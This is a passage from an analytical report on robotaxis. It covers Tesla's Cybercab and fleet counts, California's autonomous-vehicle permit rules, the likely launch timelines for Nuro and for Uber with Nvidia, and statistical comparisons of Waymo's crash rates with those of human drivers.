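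So mapping can't have been the main obstacle for Tesla. Musk said Tesla was waiting for version 15 before expanding further. Tesla also still limits its driverless cars to certain zones. Some of those limits may exist so staff can reach a broken car, but they also suggest that Tesla doesn't yet trust the software everywhere its customers use it.

### The objection about backup sensors

Critics of the camera-only design worry mainly about low sun, fog and spray, which can impair several cameras at once. A car that also has radar and lidar is less likely to fail to detect an obstacle.

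Adding a second type of sensor helps most when the two types fail for unrelated reasons. As a hypothetical example, if cameras and radar each missed an obstacle once in 10,000 miles and their failures were unrelated, both would miss the same obstacle about once in 100 million miles. A second camera next to the first helps much less, because the sun can blind both at once. Having different sensors matters more at Level 4, where nobody in the car can notice an obstacle they miss.

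Tesla replies that people drive with their eyes, so video must contain enough information to drive well, and that a Tesla's cameras cover every direction at once and don't get tired. Musk has also argued that extra sensors make a car less safe. If the radar detects an obstacle and the cameras don't, the software has to choose which to use, and it may brake hard when nothing is there. Musk says this is why Tesla turned off the radar in its cars.

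The second reply describes a real problem, but engineers can evidently manage it, since Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles with three kinds of sensor. Disagreement between two sensors is also a sign that something is wrong, and the car can respond by slowing down. The comparison with human eyes is a better argument that a camera-only car is possible than that it is as safe as one with lidar. Lidar has also become far cheaper since Musk began dismissing it in the 2010s, which weakens the cost argument.

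In autumn 2026 Motor1 reported that Musk had blamed grey kittens for keeping Tesla's robotaxis off the road at night. A camera may miss a small grey animal on dark asphalt that a lidar may detect. Soon afterwards, on 11 November, Tesla's Model Ys began running driverless around the clock in Dallas, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). Tesla evidently judged that the cars there could see well enough to drive at night, but the longer hours don't show how well they see.

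### The Cybercab in 2026

Tesla's robotaxi service began with Model Ys, which are ordinary family cars. Tesla designed the Cybercab only for robotaxi work, with two seats and without the steering wheel and pedals that a driverless taxi doesn't need. Most taxi trips carry one or two people, so Tesla loses few customers by leaving out the back seats, though groups of three or more will need a larger car.

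The Cybercab was still in pilot production in the spring. In July Tesla told shareholders that it had begun production at the Texas factory, but dropped volume production from its plan for the year. It was building the Cybercab far more slowly than the Model Y.

Paid Cybercab rides began in Austin on 3 September. In October, Tesla's vice president of engineering, Lars Moravy, said every car was going into the company's own fleet (Potter, *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026*). The cars began serving Dallas in November, and Tesla announced that Miami would follow on 10 December. Federal regulators are examining how Tesla certified a car with no brake pedal.

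Tesla opened orders to invited customers on 13 November. The Cybercab requires a non-refundable $1,000 deposit and costs $29,990, including the first month of driving software, which then costs $299 a month (Klender, 2026, *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries*). The first year would therefore cost $33,279 before tax, insurance and electricity. The monthly fee may come down, since Musk has called it too high (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Tesla makes major Cybercab announcement as driverless vehicle goes on sale*).

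At the shareholder meeting on 3 December, Musk said Tesla would sell "a few" Cybercabs that month and expected larger numbers sometime in 2027. One reason for the hurry was a bet with the technology reviewer Marques Brownlee, who promised in 2024 to shave his head if any customer received a Cybercab for $30,000 or less by the end of 2026. "I do hate losing bets," Musk told shareholders (Landymore, 2026, *Elon Musk Is Rushing a Tesla Business Move*). Moravy had given a more serious reason in October, that Tesla wanted to learn from a small number of owners first. Whatever the reason, a few sales in December are weak evidence of how many Cybercabs Tesla can build.

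### Battery packs and the limit on output

In its July letter, Tesla named battery packs (the cells with their casing, cooling and electronics) as the main near-term limit on building more vehicles. A shortage of packs may help explain why Tesla was using only about 80% of its capacity, though weak demand could have the same effect.

The letter described a limit on Tesla's vehicles in general. If Cybercabs and Model Ys compete for the same pack production, every extra robotaxi could mean one fewer family car sold. But the limit can't explain why the robotaxi fleet is still small. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) gives that total for late November, and Tesla builds as many cars across all models in less than six hours. Tesla could have added 10,000 robotaxis in 2026 by setting aside two days' worth of Model Ys.

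Tesla intends to build hundreds of thousands of Cybercabs a year. At that volume, battery packs and factory space would matter. It plans to end Cybertruck production in Texas by late summer 2027 to make room. IT之家 also reports that Tesla will spend €3 billion on its Berlin site, including a plant that could build up to a million Cybercabs a year after opening in 2029.

Musk's long-term aim is to build one Cybercab every ten seconds, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). He gave no date for this. A line that ran at that speed without stopping would make about 3.2 million a year, about 40% more than the listed capacity of all Tesla's current car factories. In the month to late November, the number of Cybercabs on the Texas register rose by 534, a rate of about 6,400 a year. Tesla may have built others that it hasn't registered, but it is still very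 far from Musk's target.

### Cars on the register and cars in service

According to InsideEVs, Musk predicted in May 2025 that Tesla would have about 1,000 robotaxis within a few months. Tesla first ran without safety operators on 22 January 2026, using one car, and had eight a month later. The first official figure came on 28 May, when new Texas rules required companies to register their self-driving vehicles. Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo's* (2026) reported that Tesla had registered 42 and Waymo 577.

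By 17 November Tesla had 1,507 cars (773 Cybercabs and 734 Model Ys) and Waymo had 1,321. Tesla had added about twice as many cars as Waymo in less than six months, which is the best evidence so far for its manufacturing argument. Tesla nominally reached the 1,000 cars Musk had forecast, but about a year late.

A registered car isn't necessarily carrying passengers. Waymo's registered total, for example, is well above the roughly 500 cars that Bloomberg listed it as running in its four Texas cities at the start of September. Waymo has probably added some since, but is unlikely to have added 800. Similarly, Hale reports that riders had logged only 518 of Tesla's 1,107 registered Cybercabs. Riders will miss some cars, particularly new ones, so more than 518 may be in service, but the 1,107 registrations can't all be counted as cars in service.

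The register also doesn't show which city a car operates in. The main source for that is Robotaxi Tracker, an independent website that combines riders' sightings with public data. It also checks the waiting times in Tesla's app at different places and works out the smallest number of cars that could explain them. For example, if the app offers a three-minute wait at five places far apart at once, there must be at least five cars. According to Robotaxi Tracker, this estimate will generally be lower than the full fleet.

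The clearest counts by city come from the spring, when the fleet was small enough to count almost car by car. Electrek published the site's figures from around late April. CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Unsupervised Robotaxi Count IS Growing* (2026) gave another set in mid-May, and EVXL's *Tesla Robotaxi Fleet Filings Reveal Just 42 Texas Vehicles* (2026) gave a third at the end of May.

| Period in 2026 | Driverless in Austin | Driverless in Dallas | Driverless in Houston | Bay Area, with an operator | Published by |
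|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About late April | 19 | 3 | 3 | 107 | Electrek |
| Mid-May | 27 | 5 | 6 | Not given | CleanTechnica |
| Week to 26 May | 14 | 3 | 3 | Not given | EVXL |

The number falls in late May partly because the April figures include every driverless car verified up to then, while the last row includes only those that carried passengers within one week. In mid-May Austin had 48 cars carrying riders in all, so about 21 presumably still had a safety operator. By 20 August the whole Austin fleet seemed to be driverless, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026).

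The fleet has since grown much larger. On 2 December, Robotaxi Tracker listed more than 1,300 Tesla robotaxis across all cities, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. That is a better guide than the Texas register, which would have listed about 1,840 cars if the number of Model Ys hadn't changed since mid-November. Most of the 1,300 are probably driverless, since the great majority operate in Texas and Florida. But the total isn't a count of cars working on a single day, and it doesn't separate driverless cars from those with operators.

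Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, reported that Tesla drove more miles than Waymo in Austin during one week in October. Musk called it no contest, though Waymo was driving seven times as many miles a week as Tesla nationwide. Tesla announced a total of 10 million miles on 2 December, but Kothari notes that it didn't say whether this included miles with safety operators. By mid-October, Tesla's cars had driven 608,130 driverless miles in Dallas, its second-busiest city by that measure.

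### What riders get in the Bay Area

Tesla has no driverless service in either of the cities where Uber and Nvidia plan to start. In the Bay Area, its ride-hailing cars have a person behind the wheel who watches the road while the software drives. The software is the supervised version, like the one Tesla's customers use.

The Bay Area fleet has probably shrunk. 刘 wrote in June that Tesla had withdrawn 158 cars with safety operators from the region. Tesla can't have ended the service completely, because the *Tesla Robotaxi Tracker* (2026) from Basenor, an accessories seller, still listed it in July with a safety driver. Tesla may have decided that cars with paid drivers weren't worth the money when it could run driverless ones in Texas, where the rules are looser.

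If this arrangement continues into 2027, Tesla and the Uber–Nvidia partnership could both offer Bay Area riders self-driving cars with operators, on the same streets as Waymo's driverless cars. Once it had permission, Tesla could change this faster than the others because it could send hundreds of cars from its nearby Fremont factory. They would have to be Model Ys at first, because the Cybercabs are built in Texas.

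### Stuck cars and private owners

A driverless car sometimes gets stuck, for example behind a delivery van blocking the lane or at a roadworks barrier. Anyone with a licence can get into a stuck Model Y and drive it away, but nobody can drive a Cybercab from inside. Musk told shareholders that Tesla's staff now move stuck Cybercabs remotely.

That works for a company fleet with people on duty, but Tesla hadn't yet finished the software that would let a private owner rescue the car. Levin reports in *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says* that Musk expected it "in like a week or two". That would be just in time for the first deliveries, but would leave very little time to test a function that an owner may need at night, with traffic building up behind the car. Until the software is ready, Tesla would have to support each owner's car much as it supports its own fleet.

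A privately owned Cybercab will drive only within certain zones and only while the owner pays the monthly fee. Tesla won't provide insurance, and for now the owner can't send the car out to earn fares.

This last restriction removes an important part of Tesla's original promise. If owners could lend their cars to the robotaxi service, Tesla would get a fleet that other people had paid for and could call on extra cars on a Friday evening, much as Uber calls on human drivers. Musk still wants such a network and compared it to Uber and Airbnb at the meeting, but gave no start date. He also warned a shareholder who hoped to own a Cybercab that "the taxi life is a hard life", because passengers sometimes do unpleasant things in the cars.

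## How long it takes to go from first tests to driverless service

Waymo got its first California approval in 2014 and permission to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco nine years later, in August 2023. Uber and Nvidia hope to start service in the same area within about 15 months of announcing their plan. They can draw on what the industry learned in those nine years, but they still need a similar series of permits.

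### California's permits in order

The DMV decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads, and the CPUC decides whether a company may carry passengers in it and charge them. San Francisco's transport agency, the SFMTA, notes that every CPUC permit for self-driving cars depends on one from the DMV.

In California, a company first needs a DMV permit to test with a safety operator in the driver's seat. To grant one, the DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the company to have tested the car in controlled conditions that resemble the roads it will use, and to show that it could pay $5 million in damages. The permit then covers public roads across the state. The public may ride in test cars, but the company can't charge them or receive any other compensation, which seems to rule out a fee from Uber too.

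To test with nobody in the driver's seat, the company needs a driverless testing permit. To get one, it must already have driven at least 50,000 autonomous miles with operators, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The permit covers only the area and conditions the company has specified, such as certain counties, speeds and weather, and rides must still be free. The company also has to describe its remote assistance, including the average and longest delays on the link between the car and the staff.

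The last DMV permit is for deployment, which means running the cars outside a testing programme. For driverless deployment, the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) requires the company to drive another 50,000 miles under its driverless testing permit, throughout the area it wants to serve. A company can also apply to deploy cars with a person in the driver's seat, and for these the 50,000 miles with operators are enough.

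The CPUC has four permits for passenger service. "Drivered" is the state's word for a car with a safety operator.

| Service | CPUC permit | Fares | DMV permit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator aboard | Drivered Pilot | No | Testing with an operator |
| Operator aboard | Drivered Deployment | Yes | Deployment |
| Driverless | Driverless Pilot | No | Driverless testing |
| Driverless | Driverless Deployment | Yes | Deployment |

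Uber could therefore launch with an operator in each car and offer either free or paid rides, which require different permits. It could offer free rides once the cars had a testing permit and a Drivered Pilot permit. To charge for rides, even with an operator in the car, it would need deployment permits from both agencies. Waymo and Cruise had to carry passengers for free until they received the state's first Drivered Deployment permits in February 2022 (CPUC, 2022).

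Tesla's Bay Area service avoids this sequence because the DMV's rules apply only to Level 3 and above, and Tesla's supervised software is Level 2. Nvidia and Uber can't easily do the same. The DMV treats a car as autonomous if its maker designed it to reach Level 3 or above, even when a person is watching the road, and Uber has already advertised these cars as Level 4.

### What changed in 2026

The 50,000-mile minimums are part of rules the DMV adopted on 28 April 2026. No other state requires a specific number of test miles, according to Sidley.

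The mileage minimums won't delay a well-funded company much. Fifty cars that each drove 100 autonomous miles a day would cover 50,000 miles in ten days. That distance is far too short to show that a car is safe. Sidley cites research that found it would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate safety as measured by deaths and injuries.

The new safety case is a greater burden. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car doesn't pose an unreasonable risk. It must cover 14 areas, including how the driving system fits into the vehicle, who maintains the fleet, what remote staff can see and how the company investigates a crash. Waymo can cover most of these areas from its own records, but for the March plan somebody has to combine evidence from Nvidia, Uber and a carmaker into one argument.

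The DMV will review each safety case and may bring in outside experts. Its testing rules give it ten business days to tell an applicant whether the paperwork is complete, but set no deadline for the review that follows. For deployment, it must also give public notice and find that the risk is not "unreasonable", a term the rules don't define, according to Covington's *California’s New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). An applicant therefore can't calculate an approval date, even if it completes its test miles quickly.

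A company with a deployment permit must apply again for certain changes, such as operating on different days. The new application requires at least 25,000 more test miles and an updated safety case. This could slow Uber and Nvidia if they start in a small area and later want to expand.

Other changes affect daily operation. Since July, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and must tell their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message. The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, area or speed without withdrawing its permit, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). These rules did not change the CPUC's separate requirements.

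### Who holds which permits

| Company | From the DMV | From the CPUC |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Testing with and without an operator; deployment | Driverless Deployment |
| Nuro | Testing with an operator; driverless testing of the Lucid Gravity; an older deployment permit for delivery vehicles | Drivered Pilot |
| Tesla | Testing with an operator | None listed for self-driving cars |
| Nvidia | Testing with an operator | None listed |

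The entries for Nvidia and Tesla rest partly on old lists. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025) lists both among 30 companies that could test with an operator in March 2025. The CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* lists neither, but it is undated and omits the permit Nuro received in May 2026. A more recent article, *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (Faisal, 2026), names the six companies permitted to do driverless testing as Nuro, Waymo, Zoox, WeRide, Tensor and AutoMo. So Nvidia and Tesla were apparently both still at the first step in late November.

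Tesla has barely used its permit. It reported no autonomous test miles in California in 2025, for the sixth year in a row, according to EVXL's *Tesla vs. Waymo* (2026), which summarises a Reuters investigation. CBT News puts Tesla's total since 2016 at 562 miles. Waymo recorded more than 13 million test miles and won seven approvals between 2014 and 2023. Tesla could reach 50,000 miles within days if it used enough cars, so its low mileage is a choice. But it can't skip the testing stage, and its driverless miles in Texas don't appear to count, because the miles must be driven under a California permit.

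Mercedes-Benz, which probably makes Nvidia's launch car, also had a permit to test with an operator in 2025. Its deployment permit was for a Level 3 system that worked on freeways in daytime at up to 40 miles an hour, which is of little use to a robotaxi. Uber and Nvidia haven't said which company will apply for the permits. In the Nuro project, Nuro obtained them, although Uber will own and operate the fleet. If Nvidia does the same, it will have to answer to regulators for a passenger service, which is new for a company that usually sells to carmakers.

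### Nuro and Lucid as a yardstick

Nuro is the best comparison for Nvidia because it is also putting its software into another company's car for Uber, in one of the same launch areas. Uber, Nuro and Lucid announced their project in July 2025. Lucid delivered the first test cars that September, and in October people were still driving them by hand, according to Bloomberg's *Uber to Take on Waymo in San Francisco With Lucid Robotaxis* (2025).

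| Step | Date | Months since autonomous tests began |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous road tests with operators | December 2025 | 0 |
| Rides for Uber employees, with operators | April 2026 | 4 |
| Driverless testing permit and Drivered Pilot permit | By May 2026 | 5 |
| Driverless road tests | 24 November 2026 | 11 |
| Public launch, as planned | First quarter of 2027 | 13 to 15 |

Faisal dates the driverless testing permit to May, though InsideEVs puts it in April. Electrek reported that it allows testing in Santa Clara and San Mateo counties, day or night, at up to 45 miles an hour. The tests so far have been in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale, not in San Francisco as some headlines said. The permit as reported doesn't cover San Francisco.

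Nuro left the permit unused for about six months. When the DMV granted it, the company told TechCrunch that it wasn't quite ready to start (*Nuro receives driverless testing permit ahead of Uber robotaxi service launch*). Before removing the operators, it ran large-scale simulations and tested on a closed course in Las Vegas with pedestrians and with vehicles that failed to give way. The wait was therefore mostly for the system to be ready, so faster DMV approval would not have shortened it much.

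The launch date has slipped too. In January and still in June, the partners expected to start public rides in the Bay Area before the end of 2026. GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026) reports that they now expect to start them in the first quarter of 2027, after employees have taken driverless rides.

Even that date is tight. In May, Nuro still needed a DMV deployment permit and driverless permission from the CPUC, and the partners did not announce either one in November. If the ordinary minimum applies, Nuro must also drive 50,000 driverless miles, which its fleet of more than 100 cars could do in a few weeks. But Nuro already had a deployment permit for its delivery vehicles, and if the DMV treats the Lucid as a change to that permit, the minimum drops to 25,000 miles, which can include miles with operators. The partners could also open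 with free rides under a Driverless Pilot permit, which doesn't require deployment approval from the DMV.

Nuro's progress on the road is harder to judge. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, criticised the planned robotaxi because Nuro's operators took over 244 times in 157,561 miles in 2025, or once every 646 miles, compared with about once every 2,044 miles the year before. But the reporting year ended on 30 November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), and the Lucid cars began autonomous tests only in December, so the figures must come from Nuro's other test vehicles. They also depend on where the cars drove and how cautious the operators were, and the DMV warns against using them to compare companies.

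### What this means for Nvidia's 2027 date

There is no public evidence that data-collection or test cars for the Uber–Nvidia plan are on the road in Los Angeles or the Bay Area. Uber and Nvidia haven't announced any, and they still haven't named the carmaker.

The companies may have started quietly. California requires a permit only when a car drives itself, so people could be collecting data in hand-driven cars without any public record. Nvidia could also be testing with human operators under its existing permit. In February 2026 the DMV published each company's test mileage for the year to November 2025. The following year's figures would show whether Nvidia has begun autonomous tests in the state, but not whether those tests are part of this project.

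Applying Nuro's intervals to the last day of the launch window, 30 June 2027, gives very different starting dates.

| What opens by 30 June 2027 | Time Nuro needed or expects | Latest start for autonomous tests |
|---|---|---|
| Free rides with an operator | 5 months | End of January 2027 |
| Driverless rides for the public | 13 to 15 months | End of March to end of May 2026 |

The date for operator-led service is realistic. If Nvidia moved as quickly as Nuro, it could begin autonomous tests as late as January and still have a Drivered Pilot permit by June. Paid rides with an operator would take longer because the DMV would have to approve deployment first. Nuro's case can't be used to estimate how much longer, because Nuro plans to go straight to driverless service.

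Driverless service is very unlikely to open in the first half of 2027. To meet that date, Nvidia would have had to start autonomous tests in the launch car within about ten weeks of announcing the plan, and then keep to a schedule that Nuro hasn't yet completed. If Nvidia starts in January 2027 instead, the same intervals would put the start of driverless service between February and April 2028.

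Other launches suggest a similar date. Broderick reported that Motional carried Uber's passengers in Las Vegas for about nine months before it removed the operators from its cars on 2 December. Tesla took seven months in Austin to run its first car without an operator. If Uber and Nvidia open with operators at the end of June 2027 and then need seven to nine months, they will go driverless between late January and the end of March 2028. Neither Nevada nor Texas has California's mileage minimums, so these intervals may be too short for Los Angeles.

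### Why Nvidia might be faster or slower than Nuro

Nvidia's simulation tools are its best reason to expect a faster launch. Engineers can take one difficult junction, change the traffic and the light, and run it thousands of times before a test car goes there. They can use the road tests mainly to check what they learned. But Nuro also used large-scale simulation and still took almost a year to reach driverless tests. Nvidia will gain time only if its simulator finds more of the mistakes that matter. Nvidia can use simulation results as evidence in a safety case, but they can't replace the required miles on public roads.

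Nvidia also hopes that a model trained on many cities will need little adjustment for a new city. This could help most in Los Angeles, where Nuro hasn't announced a launch. But Uber and Bolt still plan to collect local data before they carry passengers with Nvidia's software.

Uber can save Nvidia some time in the Bay Area. By mid-2027 Uber should already have depots, chargers and support staff there for the Nuro cars, and much of this could serve a second fleet. The connection between Nvidia's software and the car will still need its own tests. For example, GeekRadar reports that Nuro's software sends the Lucid a target deceleration, and the car splits the braking between its electric motors and its ordinary brakes. Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz may have already solved much of this, though only for driver assistance.

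The main reason to expect a slower launch is that Nvidia has never run a driverless passenger service. Nuro hasn't either, but it had held a driverless testing permit for a small delivery vehicle for six years before it added the Lucid. It had therefore dealt with emergency services, remote assistance and the DMV before the Lucid project began. Nuro's schedule of 13 to 15 months reflects that experience, and it has still slipped once. A more cautious estimate for Nvidia is 18 months or more, which would put driverless service in the second half of 2028 if tests start in January.

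Slow approvals, like the one that delayed Waymo's larger California service area, could lengthen the wait before driverless service. A newcomer with a small service area would give regulators a simpler case to review, but a much shorter record.

### Cars without a steering wheel

Companies don't need a federal permit to run a driverless taxi service. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for vehicles, and carmakers certify that their own cars meet them. Covington notes that NHTSA has encouraged companies to publish safety assessments for nearly a decade, but the assessments are voluntary and the agency doesn't approve them.

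Federal standards matter most for a car without normal controls. California will approve such a car for driverless deployment only if it meets every applicable federal standard or NHTSA has granted an exemption. The Lucid Gravity has a steering wheel and pedals, and an S-Class robotaxi would presumably keep them too, so this should not be a problem for either. It is a problem for Tesla's Cybercab because NHTSA is still examining how Tesla certified it.

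The Cybercab faces another difficulty in California, which requires a company to start with an operator seated at driving controls. A standard Cybercab has no such controls, so Tesla would have to fit temporary ones to some Cybercabs or persuade the DMV to accept miles from Model Ys. Uber and Nvidia can use the same car for all three of their phases because it keeps its steering wheel, even if the wheel takes up space later.

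The SELF-DRIVE Act, which was before Congress in May 2026, would stop states from restricting a driving system whose maker has developed a safety case. If it passed, California might no longer be able to require 50,000 miles at each stage. Sidley considered its prospects uncertain, so Uber and Nvidia can't count on it, and it wouldn't make the software ready any sooner.

### Twenty-eight cities by 2028

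Waymo opened eight metropolitan areas between early February and 1 September 2026, slightly more than one a month. This was its fastest expansion, since its first six had taken more than five years. After Los Angeles and the Bay Area, Uber and Nvidia would need 26 more cities to reach their target.

| Case | Months available | New cities a month |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, February to September 2026 | 7 | 1.1 |
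| Driverless in California by June 2027, 28 cities by the end of 2028 | 18 | 1.4 |
| Driverless in California by June 2027, 28 cities by the start of 2028 | 6 | 4.3 |
| Driverless in California by April 2028, 28 cities by the end of 2028 | 8 | 3.3 |

Even in the easiest case, Uber and Nvidia would have to open cities about a quarter faster than Waymo ever has. At Waymo's best rate, they would have about 22 cities by the end of 2028. If driverless service in California doesn't start until April 2028, in their first year they would need to open cities at almost three times Waymo's rate.

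Uber has a few ways to go faster. It can prepare many cities at once, and it doesn't have to wait for California before going driverless in a state with lighter rules. It also needs very few cars to count a city as launched. Twenty cars in each of 28 cities would be 560, well within the 2,000 that Uber expects to have on its app in 2027, and human drivers could cover the rest of the demand.

But even small fleets need local tests, trained staff and permission to operate, and the 28 cities are spread over four continents. A California permit isn't valid in Munich or Sydney. Bolt needs regulators' approval before it can begin in Madrid with Nvidia's software in 2027, and every Wayve car on Uber's app in London still has a licensed driver. Waymo's eight new areas were all in one country, where it had years of driverless experience and often needed no new vehicle. Uber and Nvidia could plausibly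 have cars with operators on board in many of the 28 cities by the end of 2028, but to offer driverless service in all of them by then, they would have to expand much faster than any company has so far.

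## What the safety records show

Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Tesla's had driven nearly 2 million by the end of September, and Nvidia's software had driven none in a passenger service. Only Waymo has enough miles to compare its serious crashes with those of human drivers. The comparison is easy to get wrong, mainly because robotaxi companies report many small bumps that people don't.

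### What counts as a crash

Researchers usually measure crashes per million miles, since a growing fleet will have more crashes even if it drives better. Under a standing order from NHTSA, robotaxi companies must report any physical contact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. A human driver's crash usually enters the statistics only if the police file a report, so a minor scrape that a robotaxi company would have to report probably goes uncounted when a person is driving. Waymo cites an NHTSA estimate that people don't report about 60% of crashes that only damage property, or 32% of those that injure someone.

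National statistics can also mislead because they often count crashes, not vehicles. A collision between two human drivers counts as one crash, though it involves two cars. In 2022, Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles, and police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi company counts every crash that one of its cars is in, so the fair comparison is with the vehicle rate of 3.3.

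Waymo estimates human crash rates from police-reported crashes and total miles driven in the counties it serves, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most, because busy downtown streets have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs. For injury crashes, it also raises the human rate to account for unreported crashes. It doesn't make this correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

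### Why severe crashes take so many miles to compare

If a small fleet has had no serious crashes, it may just have been lucky. Suppose human drivers have r crashes of some kind per million miles, and a robotaxi fleet drives N million miles. If the fleet were exactly as safe as the human drivers, it would expect r × N such crashes, and its chance of having none would be:

chance of none = e^(−r × N)

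This chance falls to 5%, a common cut-off in statistics, when r × N is about 3. So a fleet with a perfect record needs about 3 ÷ r million miles before luck becomes an unlikely explanation.

For deaths, *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate at around 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. Taking 1.25, r is 0.0125, and the fleet would need:

3 ÷ 0.0125 = 240 million miles

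A single death would raise the requirement to about 380 million miles. Less severe crashes are much more common and need far less driving.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed with no such crash |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.0125 | 240 million |

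The first three rates are Waymo's estimates for human drivers on the city streets it serves. The death rate covers the whole country, including freeways, so the last row is only a rough guide.

Waymo has driven about 19 times the distance needed to assess serious injuries, but only slightly more than the distance needed to assess deaths. Waymo combines serious injuries and deaths into one category, which is sensible with this many miles.

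### Waymo compared with human drivers

Waymo's latest results cover 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table shows how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts in the first three rows are approximate because they were calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction |
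|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

These counts include crashes that were someone else's fault. Waymo's cars did best at junctions, with 15 injury crashes against an expected 404 for human drivers. They did less well in rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. That is about half the human rate, but rear-end crashes make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes.

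Three serious crashes is a small number, but chance can't explain a gap of 3 against 58. Even a pessimistic estimate based on those three crashes would put the reduction at about 85%. Waymo needs a police report to confirm that an injury was serious, and it marks a case as unknown if the report hasn't arrived by publication. The count could therefore rise, but if it doubled, the reduction would still be about 90%.

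Waymo's injury crash rate was 90% below the human rate in San Francisco but 65% below it in Los Angeles. This is mostly because Waymo's estimate for human drivers is much higher in San Francisco, at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles compared with 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's rates in the two cities were closer, at 0.67 and 0.86. If Nvidia's cars had the same injury rate in both launch cities, they would show a much larger reduction relative to human drivers in San Francisco.

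Waymo's employees designed this comparison, and the company has an interest in the result. The method comes from papers its researchers published in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The latest, from 2025, covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo uses crash reports that NHTSA publishes and lets anyone download its mileage data, so outsiders can check the arithmetic. The result has been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an earlier paper in the series that found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles.

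Insurance claims are a useful second measure because they depend more on who was responsible. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reductions were still 86% and 90% compared with people driving the newest cars, which have features such as automatic braking, so Waymo's advantage isn't mainly due to having newer cars.

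The most independent support comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes per mile in four cities, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo quotes the institute's chief research officer on its website under the heading of research partners, so the two organisations have some connection. But IIHS criticised the federal reporting system that all these studies rely on, and its president said the finding applied "on a limited scale".

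Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) object that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped. The result therefore doesn't show how well they would drive on unfamiliar roads, in heavy snow or on freeways. The human average also includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so a careful driver would be harder to beat.

Empty cars must also lower Waymo's injury rate per mile somewhat. Almost half of Waymo's miles in California last summer had no rider aboard, while a human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be hurt. This probably isn't a large part of the explanation, because airbag deployments, which depend much less on who is in the car, fell by the same 82%.

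Waymo is less careful in its publicity. In September it announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries, which assumes that human drivers would otherwise have driven all the same miles, including those the cars drove empty. The evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the average driver on the same city streets is very strong, but the number of injuries avoided is a much rougher estimate.

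### Minor contacts in California

The CPUC's figures include almost all collisions. Hubbard found that Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 in the second. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in the third quarter, so its rate was 6.0 collisions per million miles, the lowest in the seven quarters of data the CPUC has published in this format.

Waymo's crash rate in the CPUC data can't be compared directly with the national figure of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, though it is almost twice as high. The CPUC counts any contact, however slight, while the national figure includes only crashes reported to the police. In Waymo's federal reports, 41% of crashes with other vehicles or objects changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour. Few people would call the police about those, and nobody knows how many human drivers have.

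The figures are more useful for tracking Waymo over time. The rate was about 10.3 per million miles in the second quarter, so it fell by roughly 40%, too much to be chance. Part of the fall may come from the extra empty driving, if those miles were on quieter streets. But collisions per ride also fell by about 29%, so Waymo's cars probably got better at avoiding minor collisions.

### Roadworks, school buses and floods

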